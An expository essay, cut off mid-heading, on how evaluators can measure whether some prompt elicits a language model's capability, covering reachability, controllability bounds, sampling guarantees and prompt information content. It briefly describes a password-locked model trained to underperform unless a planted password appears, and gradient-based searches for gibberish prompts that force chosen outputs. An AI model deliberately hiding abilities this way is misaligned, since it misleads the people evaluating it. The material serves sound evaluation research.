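# Measuring how hard it is to reach a prompt that elicits a capability

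## Why the existence of a working prompt settles little

A large language model that fails a task under one wording of the request sometimes succeeds under another, so anyone who wants to say what the model can do has to decide which wordings count. An evaluator who counts only the first one tried will miss abilities that a slightly better request would have brought out. But if the evaluator counts every possible wording, they will credit the model with abilities that nobody could elicit in practice, or that the wording itself supplied.

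One way to handle this is to measure *reachability*. An eliciting prompt is an input that gets the model to show a target behaviour at or above a stated success rate, and its reachability is how easily a given searcher, with given means, could find it. Possible measures include the prompt's length, the resources needed to find it, its distance from ordinary phrasing and the chance that real users would write it. The same prompt can be easy to reach by one measure and hard to reach by another.

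A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the prompt is the text it is given to continue. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a philosophical paper on model evaluation, describes the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, a step called sampling. The function then runs again on the longer list. Unless the procedure always picks the top-scoring token, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a prompt has a success rate.

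How much a prompt's wording matters has changed over the years. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that models did much better at arithmetic when the prompt contained examples with the reasoning written out. Kojima and colleagues later got models to reason explicitly using a short trigger phrase and no examples. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes both results, along with later work in which formatting changes that preserved a prompt's meaning changed open models' scores.

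Scores seem to vary much less between prompts for newer models, which developers train to reason before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of these models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with detailed reasoning instructions, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and no model's overall score differed significantly between prompts, though the results for the two smallest models were too noisy to establish that the prompts were equivalent. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, reports a similar result for competition maths. Across prompts that varied in wording, detail, layout and answer format, the standard deviation of the average scores was 0.77 points for Nemotron, 0.51 for a Qwen3 model and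 1.14 for GPT-OSS 20B.

So for strong reasoning models on standard exams, one sensible wording now works about as well as another. But Ku's larger models already scored close to the ceiling on the bare question, and both tests used only sensible prompts. Neither test covers a model that fails under every ordinary wording, so it remains open whether some odder prompt would work on such a model, and what it would mean if one did.

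### Counting any prompt that works

Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who work with models often take the ability claim "the model can do X" to mean "some prompt makes it do X reliably". They call their precise version of this reading the *orthodox analysis*, after an account of the word "can" that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer.

Stating it takes a few pieces. A query is one instance of the task, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34 for the task of addition. A success condition settles which outputs count as right, here 57. A prompting strategy is a procedure that turns a query into an input for the model, for instance by placing the two numbers in the template "What is x + y?". Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the scoring function alone. They treat everything around it as background conditions: the prompting strategy, the sampling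 procedure, even the way the software cuts text into tokens. On the orthodox analysis, a model M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions B in which M reliably does X across the queries for X. With *r* for the success rate that counts as reliable:

$$\exists B:\ \Pr_{q}\big[\,M \text{ succeeds on } q \text{ under } B\,\big] \ \ge\ r$$

The definition has two merits. First, it requires reliability, which rules out flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but nobody would conclude that it can add. Second, the definition's "there is some B" clause prevents one failure from counting as an inability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is tested on whether she understands that other people can hold false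 beliefs, and who fails only because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A model may likewise fail because a prompt is awkwardly worded, and under the orthodox analysis, a better prompt can show that it has the capability.

### The user who asks for 57

Harding and Sharadin still find the analysis too weak, because a model can succeed by coincidence. In their example, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct but is no evidence that the model can add, since it only repeated the number it was given. If the user asked for 24 + 34 instead, a model that was adding would output 58, while a model that was following the instruction would still output 57.

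In a second version, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and then asks for the same sum. If the model is equally likely to pick any of the eleven whole numbers in that range, it will answer 57 about once in eleven tries. With this prompt, a change that should make no difference, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign, may well change the answer.

The reliability clause excludes a fixed instruction to output 57, which gives the right answer only for pairs that sum to 57. But Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as an arbitrary function from queries to inputs, so the strategy can do the addition itself. For example, it could work out x + y, write "Whatever I ask, output" followed by the result, and then pose the question. Any model that can copy a number would succeed on every pair, and so would count as able to add under the orthodox analysis. The same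 trick works for every task whose answer someone can write into a prompt, so the existence of a working prompt shows almost nothing unless there is a limit on what the prompt may contain.

A model can also succeed by coincidence when nobody has rigged the prompt. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, which scored well on a test of judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Much of the score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it dropped when researchers built examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset of causes and effects. Their account of capability adds a condition about what the model's output is directed at, which is meant to exclude all such cases.

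Another way to tighten the claim is to average over prompts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by a model's mean performance over a distribution *Q* of queries and a distribution *P* of prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q,\ p\sim P}\big[\,m(M;q,p)\,\big] \ \ge\ \tau$$

Here *m* is the score on one query under one prompt and τ is a baseline. The paper also requires the result to hold under small changes of wording. One rigged prompt among thousands now hardly changes the average, but neither does one excellent but unusual prompt, so a model whose skill appears only under that prompt doesn't meet the definition. The paper has to classify that skill separately, as a latent capability that prompting or other steering can draw out. Whether a model meets the definition now also depends on who chose *P*.

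### Red candy and a locked safe

Philosophers found a similar gap in accounts of human ability. On a simple, old account, a person can do something if she would succeed if she chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities quotes Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection. Lehrer imagines having a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls. He would take one from the bowl if he chose to, but the aversion makes him unable to choose to, so he can't take one. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) restates the point that the "if" sentence can be true of someone who is unable even to try. Likewise, "The model would succeed if someone gave it this prompt" can be true whether or not anyone could come to give it that prompt.

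With prompts, the usual obstacle is not knowing which one works, and a different example fits that better. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, borrows it from Erik Carlson. Maisy stands in front of a safe and doesn't know its ten-digit combination. She can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, which would open the safe. In the ordinary sense of the words, though, she can't open it. Schwarz distinguishes two readings of "can". Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because one of the things she can do would open it, but not *transparently*, because that would require, roughly, that she could open it just by deciding to.

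Which reading sounds natural depends on where the difficulty lies. In another of Schwarz's cases, Charley plays the Moonlight Sonata without knowing that it is Eddie's favourite piece. On the weak reading, "Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece" is true and substantial, because few people can play the sonata. "Maisy can open the safe" is also true on that reading, but only trivially, since nearly anyone can turn a dial.

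Typing a ten-token prompt is easy, but what the model does in response may be demanding. A strange prompt that works can therefore be good evidence about what the model can do and still be no help to a user who doesn't have it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish two claims, "M is able to do X" and "U is able to do X using M", where U is a person or a group. The existence of a working prompt is mostly evidence for the first, but someone worried about what the public will do with a model usually needs evidence for the second.

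### Five invented prompts

The later comparisons use an invented example in which a model gets most of a set of competition-style maths problems wrong when it receives each problem alone. Placing any one of five prompts before the problem raises its success rate above 80 percent.

| Invented prompt | What it contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | A request to work step by step | 8 tokens |
| B | Worked examples of similar problems | 600 tokens |
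| C | A meaningless string that an automatic search turned up | 10 tokens |
| D | A random password that the developer planted in training | 6 letters |
| E | A text that contains the answer to the problem | Varies with the answer |

The invented prompts A and B are modelled on the methods of Kojima and Wei. C looks like noise and came from a program that tried a great many strings and kept whatever raised the score. D needs a separate, password-locked copy of the imagined model, which its developer has trained to fail at maths unless the password is present. A and B would not work on that copy. E reuses the 57 trick, rewritten for each new problem.

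Hardly anyone would treat these five prompts alike in practice, but the orthodox analysis does, because the model reliably gives correct answers with each. A user might type A without thinking. B takes some work, but a maths teacher could write it in an afternoon. Nobody would come up with C unaided, although it is only two tokens longer than A. D is like the case of Maisy's safe, and only someone who has already solved the problem could write E.

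### What to fix before measuring

The comparison only makes sense once the evaluator has settled details that published evaluations often leave out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe how testers elicited the capability is a claim about one testing configuration. Its audit of the literature started from 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off, which is about the easiest detail to report. The paper estimates that around half of the audited abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general.

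The *success rule* comes first. It specifies which outputs count as correct, on how many problems, and at what rate. The right rate depends on what is at stake. Harding and Sharadin point out that a single instance of hate speech may already be a concern, whereas one correct sum would not convince anyone that a model can add. The rule also has to separate the skill from the layout of the answer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) re-examined a method that skips or repeats some of a fixed model's internal layers and had reportedly improved its maths scores. Under the original set-up, the component that chose which layers to run improved scores only where the prompt had broken the output format, and the gain disappeared when the prompt included an example. Under a rule that did not separate skill from layout, this formatting repair would have counted as better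 mathematics. For the invented task, the rule is a correct final answer, in any layout, on at least 80 percent of 200 problems that the model has not seen before.

The record should also include the *starting text*, meaning whatever the model's input already contains before anyone adds a prompt. This includes the problem itself and, in a commercial product, often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. If those instructions already tell the model to work step by step, invented prompt A adds nothing, and someone testing A could wrongly conclude that the phrase is useless. The sampling procedure, the reasoning mode and any tools belong in the same record.

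Specifying the *allowed inputs* does the most to make "some prompt works" an informative claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about theories on which being able to do something means doing it in some possible situation that meets a condition C. Until someone specifies C, such a theory is only a template. For prompts, the evaluator has to state a maximum length, whether any string of tokens is allowed or only readable language, and whether the prompt may change from problem to problem. Requiring one fixed text for all problems excludes invented prompt E as it stands, but not a long text containing the answers to all 200 problems, so the evaluator should also choose the prompt before drawing the problems.

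Last, the evaluator has to say *who is searching*, what they know and what they can use. Someone using a model through a web page can usually change only the prompt, as Harding and Sharadin note, while a researcher with the model's files can run an automatic search like the one that produced invented prompt C. Knowledge can matter more than equipment, since the developer who planted invented prompt D needs one attempt, while an outsider who knows only that the password has six lower-case letters has 308,915,776 strings to choose from.

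## Testing which outputs short prompts can reach

Once the starting text and the allowed inputs are fixed, the evaluator can find out which outputs those inputs can make the model produce. Engineers face the same kind of problem with autopilots and power grids, and they handle it with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through chosen inputs. Before designing a controller, an engineer works out which states the system can reach with the permitted inputs.

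Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this framework to language models. The state is all the text in front of the model, beginning with a starting text $x_0$. The control input is a prompt $u$, and the output $y$ is what the model generates next. The text grows by one token per step, and each token comes from either the user or the model. They made two simplifications. The model always picks its top-scoring token, so the same prompt always produces the same output. The prompt goes before the starting text, where a developer's hidden instructions would go.

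An output is reachable if at least one prompt produces it. The *reachable set* collects all the reachable outputs, and with a limit of $k$ tokens on the prompt it is

$$R^k(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{some prompt } u \text{ with } |u|\le k \text{ makes the model output } y \text{ from } u+x_0\,\}$$

The definition excludes the trivial case in which the user types $y$ in the model's place, but still allows a prompt that contains $y$ and gets the model to copy it.

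Nobody can list this set for a real model, because the number of possible outputs explodes with their length. Bhargava and colleagues therefore estimate its extent on a dataset $D$ of pairs, each consisting of a starting text and a target output. A model is *k-ε controllable* on the dataset if

$$\Pr_{(x_0,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\notin R^k(x_0)\,\big]\ \le\ \epsilon$$

In other words, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most *k* tokens yields the target. If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97 of 100 targets, then *k* is 10 and ε is 0.03. Each pair may have its own prompt, which matters a lot for capabilities.

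### Steering the next token

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tried to make three models continue each passage with one particular token. The models (Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b) date from 2023 and are long outdated, but the experimental design is still a useful template.

They used three kinds of target. The first was the actual next token in the article, with 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second was each of the 75 most likely next tokens according to the model. The third and hardest was a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, which they tried only on Falcon-7b, with 616 pairs.

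| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token, drawn at random | 46.4% | not run | not run |

These are the shares of targets for which the search found a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer. For lengths one to three, the search tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that raised the target's probability most, and then added each further token in front in the same way. For lengths of four, six, eight and ten, it used greedy coordinate gradient, which starts from random tokens. This method uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the target's probability, to shortlist replacements for each position. It then tests a batch of single-token swaps, keeps the best and repeats the process from there.

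Among the randomly drawn targets that the search reached, a token's probability after the plain starting text had almost no relation to the length of the prompt needed to elicit it. Tokens from the bottom of the model's ranking needed prompts about as long as tokens from the top did, and a prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely continuations the most likely. So a tiny initial probability is weak evidence that a short prompt couldn't elicit an output.

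This is less surprising given how many prompts there are. A vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁸ strings of ten tokens but only 65,000 possible next tokens, so it would be odd if almost none of those strings led to a given target.

The experiment doesn't show whether the other 54 percent of random targets are reachable. The search failed at every prompt length it tried, but a better search or a longer run might have succeeded. All the percentages in the table are therefore lower bounds.

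### What a short prompt can't do to an attention layer

Showing that a target is unreachable requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single component of a language model, the attention layer. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An attention layer passes information between tokens by replacing each vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. To compute the weights for one position, the layer scores how well the token there matches each token, takes the exponential of each score, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The weights are therefore positive and add up to one.

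Suppose that the prompt has *k* tokens, and consider what the layer outputs at position *i* of the starting text. Because the output is an average, it splits into a part that comes from the prompt and a part that comes from the starting text:

$$Y_i = Y_{u,i} + Y_{x,i}$$

The prompt's part can only be so large. No match score between a prompt token and a token of the starting text can exceed a certain number α, which depends on the layer's weights and on the size of the input vectors. The prompt therefore adds at most $k e^{\alpha}$ to the sum of exponentials, while the starting text adds a fixed amount $g_i$. If *C* is the greatest length that the layer can give to any one prompt token's vector, then

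$$\|Y_{u,i}\|\ \le\ \frac{k e^{\alpha}}{g_i+k e^{\alpha}}\;C$$

Without a prompt, the layer would output a vector $Y_i^{\max}$. A prompt takes weight away from the starting text and so shrinks its contribution to the output, but never below a fraction $g_i/(g_i+ke^{\alpha})$ of that vector.

Now take the output vector that someone wants at this position. The starting text's part has a component along the direction of this target and a component at right angles to it, the orthogonal component. A vector has no component at right angles to itself, so to hit the target exactly, the prompt's part has to cancel the orthogonal component completely. It can't do so if the orthogonal component is still longer, after the greatest possible shrinkage, than the largest contribution that the prompt can make. Both quantities have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves the condition of the theorem:

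$$\|Y^{\max}_{i,\perp}\|\ >\ k\,\gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{e^{\alpha}C}{g_i}$$

If this holds at even one position of the starting text, no prompt of *k* or fewer tokens can reach the target. As a made-up example, suppose the orthogonal component has length 3 and γ is 0.5. Five prompt tokens give a threshold of 2.5, so the theorem rules out every prompt of up to five tokens. Six tokens give a threshold of 3, so the theorem doesn't rule out six-token prompts, but it doesn't show that any of them work either.

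The theorem covers one attention layer, but a language model stacks many, with other nonlinear operations between them. Bhargava and colleagues call the extension to several layers an open problem. The theorem's target is also an exact set of vectors, although a model could produce the same next token from many different vectors. The bound is often loose, since α assumes the best possible match between the prompt and the starting text. An evaluator therefore can't use the theorem to certify that no short prompt will get a complete model to do something. It does explain why prompt length should matter, since a prompt with more tokens can take more weight from the text that follows it.

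### Meaningful sentences and whole distributions

The search above may use any string, including nonsense. A few months earlier, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) had restricted the question to "meaningful sentences", which are sentences that could be assembled from pieces of text on the internet, so roughly anything that a person might have written. The paper defines a "meaning" as a class of sentences that the model treats as equivalent, and studies whether a user can steer a chatbot to any given meaning.

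Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a very small probability, because a model that samples its tokens gives practically every continuation some chance. That is almost no evidence of ability, for the same reason that UNIFORM's occasional correct sums are almost none. They therefore call a model *controllable* only if a user can bring it to any meaning with near certainty, and they argue that a well-trained chatbot meets this definition.

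The strong form of the claim assumes that a well-trained model maps input meanings to output meanings effectively one-to-one and covers every meaning, so that prompt engineering can find an input for each meaning with high probability. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The paper's limited experiments test a different assumption, that the same internal representation can be used both to predict words and to classify meanings.

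Soatto and colleagues exclude gibberish prompts because they are unlike anything in the training data, and their analysis can't predict how a model will respond to them. Bhargava and colleagues object that this exclusion makes the results hard to use in practice. The better approach depends on who is searching. An evaluator who worries about automated attacks has to include gibberish prompts, including the invented prompt C. An evaluator who wants to know what people can get by asking could reasonably leave them out.

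Bhargava and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a prompt can set the model's whole distribution over next tokens, rather than just the top-scoring token. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) tested this on four models, the largest of which was Llama3-8B. They constructed target distributions with a chosen entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. For each target, they tuned a five-position prefix from several random starting points and took the smallest remaining mismatch as the measure of difficulty. Some prefixes consisted of real tokens, and others were soft prompts, input vectors that need not correspond to any token.

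Very concentrated and very even distributions were easier to reach than those in between. Soft prompts did better than real tokens but still often failed in the middle range. Wang and colleagues rejected the explanation that training pushes a model to put most of the probability on one token at a time, because models with random, untrained weights showed the same pattern and because difficulty falls again at the highest entropies. They suspect the architecture or the final step that turns scores into probabilities, but the cause is still unknown. We should expect some limit of this kind because a model computes its tens of thousands of scores from a much shorter vector and so can't produce every pattern of scores.

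Target distributions that came from a language model were easier to reach than random ones with the same entropy. Part of this is expected, because some prompt must be able to reach any distribution that the model itself produced. But the targets were still easier to reach when Wang and colleagues shuffled which token got which probability, or when they took the targets from a different model. The shape of the distribution seems to matter, particularly whether a few tokens are much more probable than the rest.

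Making one chosen token the most likely is close to the easiest target on this scale. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the right output is a distribution of answers, such as generating varied samples in given proportions.

### Asking instead of searching

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple and two universities, introduces a method for measuring which outputs a given type of prompt can reach. The evaluator chooses a distribution of inputs, such as a template request with varying numbers, and a measurement to apply to the output, such as its length. An outcome counts as reachable if inputs from that distribution lead to it often enough. A set of outcomes is controllable if it is reachable from nearly every starting text (at least 90 percent in the main experiments).

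In one experiment, researchers asked a model for a story with a specific level of formality, such as 25.65 percent, drawn evenly from the whole range. A separate classifier scored the story. If the score was off, an automatic reply told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, gave the requested and measured percentages, and asked it to try again, for up to five turns. Each test used 61 opening lines with 204 requests each, for a total of 12,444 dialogues.

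When the request included no examples, none of the three models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) covered the full range of formality within five turns. When it included five examples of texts with their formality levels, Qwen and Gemma covered the full range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3 covered 57 percent of it. Even then the models often overshot. In one dialogue in the GenCtrl appendix, when asked for 25.65 percent formality, Qwen first wrote a complaint about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27, and then one about being fed up with the rain, which scored 25.24. When asked for 96.31 percent, it wrote stiff invitations to proceed to a designated location, and the score stayed above 99 through four corrections.

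Larger models did better. In the Qwen3 family, coverage of the formality range rose steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter one. Accuracy levelled off earlier, and the 14-billion model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results don't indicate what the strongest systems can do.

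Cheng and colleagues also asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of a given type on a white background. For the best generator, FLUX-s, the correlation between requested and actual counts was above 0.9, but the typical error was about three and a half objects.

Results on other tasks were equally uneven, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma, which did well on formality, was not fully controllable when asked for an even or an odd number, while Qwen was perfect on that task. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Qwen tended to produce stock sentences about cats on mats and covered only 7 percent of the range.

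Two of the image generators produced every level of colour saturation, so the whole range was reachable, but the correlation between the requested and delivered levels was below 0.1. A reachable set includes any outcome that occurs, whether or not the prompt asked for it, so an evaluator who cares about how well a generator follows requests has to measure that separately.

### How many samples the method needs

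The method has a guarantee attached, and the argument for it is short. Sort the possible outputs into *N* outcomes, and choose a threshold *p* below which an outcome is too rare to count. If an outcome has a probability of at least *p*, then *m* independent samples all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most *N* such outcomes, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below δ, the evaluator needs

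$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and in any case no fewer than *N* samples. The formula requires no knowledge of how the model works.

For the invented maths task, suppose that an evaluator has collected a large pool of ordinary requests for help with maths problems. She draws prompts from it at random and records for each one whether the model passes or fails the 80 percent rule. That makes two outcomes. With *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05,

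$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log 0.025}{\log 0.99}\ \approx\ 367.04$$

so she needs 368 prompts. If all 368 fail, she can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a hundred prompts from this pool would have passed.

She can't conclude that no prompt in the pool works. Suppose that one request in a thousand contains the invented prompt A, the instruction to work step by step. The chance that 368 draws all miss it is $0.999^{368}$, or about 69 percent, so she will probably report a failure even though an eight-token phrase would have fixed it. The guarantee would cover such a prompt if she lowered *p* to 0.001, but she would then need 3,688 samples. No feasible sample would include the invented prompt C, which nobody in the pool would ever write.

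The proof by Cheng and colleagues supports the claim that the method would rarely miss an outcome whose probability is *p* or more. They state a stronger conclusion, that a target missing from the samples is unreachable with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They do say plainly that the guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, measurement and starting texts. Choosing inputs that resemble what real users write is a separate problem.

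In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues calculate that an example with eight levels of toxicity, *p* = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 requires 2,204 samples, but their formula gives 5,073. The error seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. With only 2,204 samples, the formula limits the chance of missing a level to 88 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

With the right sample size, the bound is, if anything, cautious. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma and the formality task by treating 10,000 responses as the true distribution and running the method 200 times. The formula gave a sample size of 104, but about 40 would have been enough.

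### Why both results can be true

In 2023, a ten-token prompt could elicit almost any likely token, but in 2026 Cheng and colleagues call control fragile because models can't reliably produce an odd number on request. Differences between the models are not the main reason for the contrast.

The two experiments allow different inputs. Bhargava and colleagues use an optimiser with access to the model's gradients to search all strings of tokens in the vocabulary, and they count a target as reached if a single string works. Random sampling would almost never find such a string. If only one of the 10⁴⁸ ten-token strings produces the target, the probability of drawing it is 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below any usable threshold *p*. Cheng and colleagues draw their inputs from a template that a person might use, and the only feedback is a sentence describing how far off the last attempt was.

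GenCtrl reports in a footnote that a manual check confirmed some input does produce the requested formality levels, including levels near 0 and near 1. The models could therefore produce these texts, but the requests failed to elicit them. In Schwarz's terms, the models' users could get such a text effectively but not transparently, just as Maisy can open the safe.

The targets also differ. A single next token depends on one run of the scoring function, and the prompt acts on it directly. Formality is a property of a whole text, in which each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so a prompt has to influence the later tokens through the earlier ones. But many texts share the same level of formality, so that target is easier to reach than a specific passage would be. Nobody has varied the inputs and the targets separately on the same model, so it's hard to say how much of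 the contrast each explains. The footnote suggests that the choice of inputs matters a lot, at least for formality.

### From one token to a capability

The 97 percent does not by itself show that models have hidden abilities that short prompts could unlock. Suppose that the answer to each of the invented maths problems is a whole number that fits in a single token. An evaluator could run Bhargava and colleagues' search on every problem, with the correct answer as the target, and it might well succeed on most of them. The model would then output the right answers to those problems, but the evaluator would have supplied those answers to the search.

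But the search raises the probability of a target that the evaluator supplies, so she has to know the answer before she starts. The strings it finds would serve the same purpose as the invented prompt E, but nobody could read them. She could test for this problem by running the same search with wrong answers as targets. If the search reaches them about as often, then its success with the right answers shows that the model is easy to steer and isn't evidence of mathematical ability. The results for random tokens suggest that the search would reach many wrong answers.

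The difference lies in the order of "some prompt" and "most problems". Write $M(u+q)$ for the model's output on problem *q* with prompt *u*, $y_q$ for the one target answer, and $S(q)$ for the set of outputs that pass the success rule. In both of the following statements, *u* has at most *k* tokens:

$$\text{Controllability:}\quad \Pr_q\big[\,\text{some } u \text{ gives } M(u+q)=y_q\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

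$$\text{Capability:}\quad \text{some } u \text{ gives}\ \ \Pr_q\big[\,M(u+q)\in S(q)\,\big]\ \ge\ r$$

Controllability allows a different prompt for each problem, so the prompt can supply the answer. To test for a capability, the evaluator must choose one prompt in advance and use it for every problem. This requirement adds a limit on the prompting strategy to Harding and Sharadin's orthodox analysis.

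As outputs get longer, short prompts can reach a smaller share of them. A model that always picks its top-scoring token gives exactly one output for each input, so it can't have more reachable outputs than inputs, as Cheng and colleagues note. With a vocabulary of 65,000, there are about 10⁹⁶ texts of twenty tokens but only 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten, so ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 10⁴⁸ of those texts. Short prompts can therefore give near-total control over single tokens but may give almost no control over which passage the model writes.

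This limit is less severe for capabilities than it looks, because an evaluator seldom needs one particular passage. A maths problem may have many acceptable solutions, and a model that already has the skill will fill in the details that the prompt leaves out, so the eight tokens of the invented prompt A can elicit a page of correct reasoning. Bhargava and colleagues couldn't detect this in their experiments because they scored only the next token and left longer outputs and step-by-step reasoning to later work.

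An evaluator can still use the core of this design: set a maximum prompt length *k*, search for the best prompt within it, and report how the share of successes changes as *k* grows. She would need to run the search on practice problems, let the model finish its reasoning, and then score a single prompt on the 200 new problems. With a limit of ten tokens, the invented prompts A and C would qualify, as would the password D on the locked copy of the model. Prompt B would be too long, although it is far easier to think of than C.

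## Measuring the length and information content of a prompt

Token count ranks the invented prompts B and C the wrong way round, partly because the token is a poor unit of length. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and counts for the same text differ more than people tend to assume. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which takes four tokens in one model and nine in the early Llama models. An eight-token limit would allow this word as a prompt for the first model but not for the early Llama models.

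A token count also treats a rare string and a common phrase alike, though the phrase is far easier to guess. Bits are a better unit. Choosing one of *M* equally likely messages conveys log₂ *M* bits, and a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens allows |*V*|ᵏ prompts of *k* tokens, so a prompt of that length carries at most

$$k\log_2|V|\ \text{bits}$$

A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 156 bits. Including shorter prompts doesn't change this figure, because there are far fewer of them.

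For ordinary language this ceiling is much too high, because most strings of tokens aren't sentences. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) count English at one bit per character, which is within Claude Shannon's 1951 range of 0.6 to 1.3. A language model can be used to calculate the surprisal of each text separately, but one bit per character is good enough for a first comparison of the invented prompts.

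| Invented prompt | Tokens | Ceiling | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (work step by step) | 8 | 125 bits | 35 bits, for 35 characters of English |
| B (worked examples) | 600 | 9,366 bits | 2,400 bits, for 2,400 characters |
| C (meaningless string) | 10 | 156 bits | 156 bits, with no pattern to exploit |
| D (password) | Depends on the tokenizer | Depends on the tokenizer | 28 bits, for six random lower-case letters |

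In bits, A is much shorter than C, which seems right. But D is now the shortest of the four and B is still the longest, so length in bits alone doesn't rank the prompts by how easily someone would come up with them. It is more useful for finding out where the answers came from.

### Whether a prompt could contain the answers

Suppose the answer to each of the invented maths problems is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 999. Each answer then holds about 10 bits. A single token can carry 15.6 bits, so the invented prompt E can easily hold the answer to its one problem. The answers to 200 problems hold almost 2,000 bits, but a ten-token prompt has room for only about 15 answers. If one fixed prompt of that length produces 160 correct answers, most of the information in those answers must have come from the model and the problems.

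A stricter version allows for lucky guesses. Assume that the model lacks the skill, so that under any one fixed prompt it gets each problem right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A standard bound says that it gets at least a fraction *r* of *N* problems right with a probability of at most $2^{-ND}$, where

$$D = r\log_2\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{1-p}$$

There are |*V*|ᵏ prompts of *k* tokens, so the probability that even one of them does so well is at most |*V*|ᵏ times as large. Luck and smuggled answers are therefore ruled out when

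$$N D\ \gg\ k\log_2|V|$$

With *p* = 1/1000 and *r* = 0.8, *D* is 7.25 bits per problem, or 1,450 bits for 200 problems. A ten-token prompt has only 156 bits, so the invented prompt C easily passes the test. It would pass even if someone had found it by trying every ten-token string on those same 200 problems.

With 200 problems, the evaluator can't rule out that Prompt B contains the answers, because 600 tokens can hold up to 9,366 bits. Ruling it out would take well over 1,300 problems. Multiple-choice and true-or-false tests also need many more questions, since each answer contains so little information. For true-or-false questions, *p* is 0.5 and *D* falls to 0.28 bits, so ten tokens could in principle hold enough information for 80 percent accuracy on about 560 questions.

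Prompt E changes with every problem, so the evaluator has to count all its versions together. Even at one token each, 200 versions can carry 3,122 bits, more than the 1,450 required, so E gets no credit on the test however short each version is.

One assumption to check in practice is that no simple rule predicts the answers. If most of the answers were 57, the rule "output 57" would score well on thousands of problems, so *p* should be the success rate of the best simple rule, not of a blind guess.

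The other assumption is that the model has not already seen the answers. Arora and Zhang faced the same problem when they asked how far published image classifiers might have adapted to a much-used test set. They counted the bits needed to describe a classifier to an imaginary referee who knows everything about the field up to the day the test set was created, and nothing after it. Depending on the counting rules, 426 to 1,032 bits were enough for the well-known network ResNet-152. Since the test set had 50,000 images, a description this short leaves room for only a little overfitting. The network's measured error was 4.5 percent, and the upper bound on its true error was 7.4 to 9.5 percent, depending on the counting rules. When measuring a prompt, the model takes the referee's place, so its training should have ended before anyone wrote the questions. Otherwise a short prompt may only retrieve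 memorised answers.

### Prompts tuned on the questions

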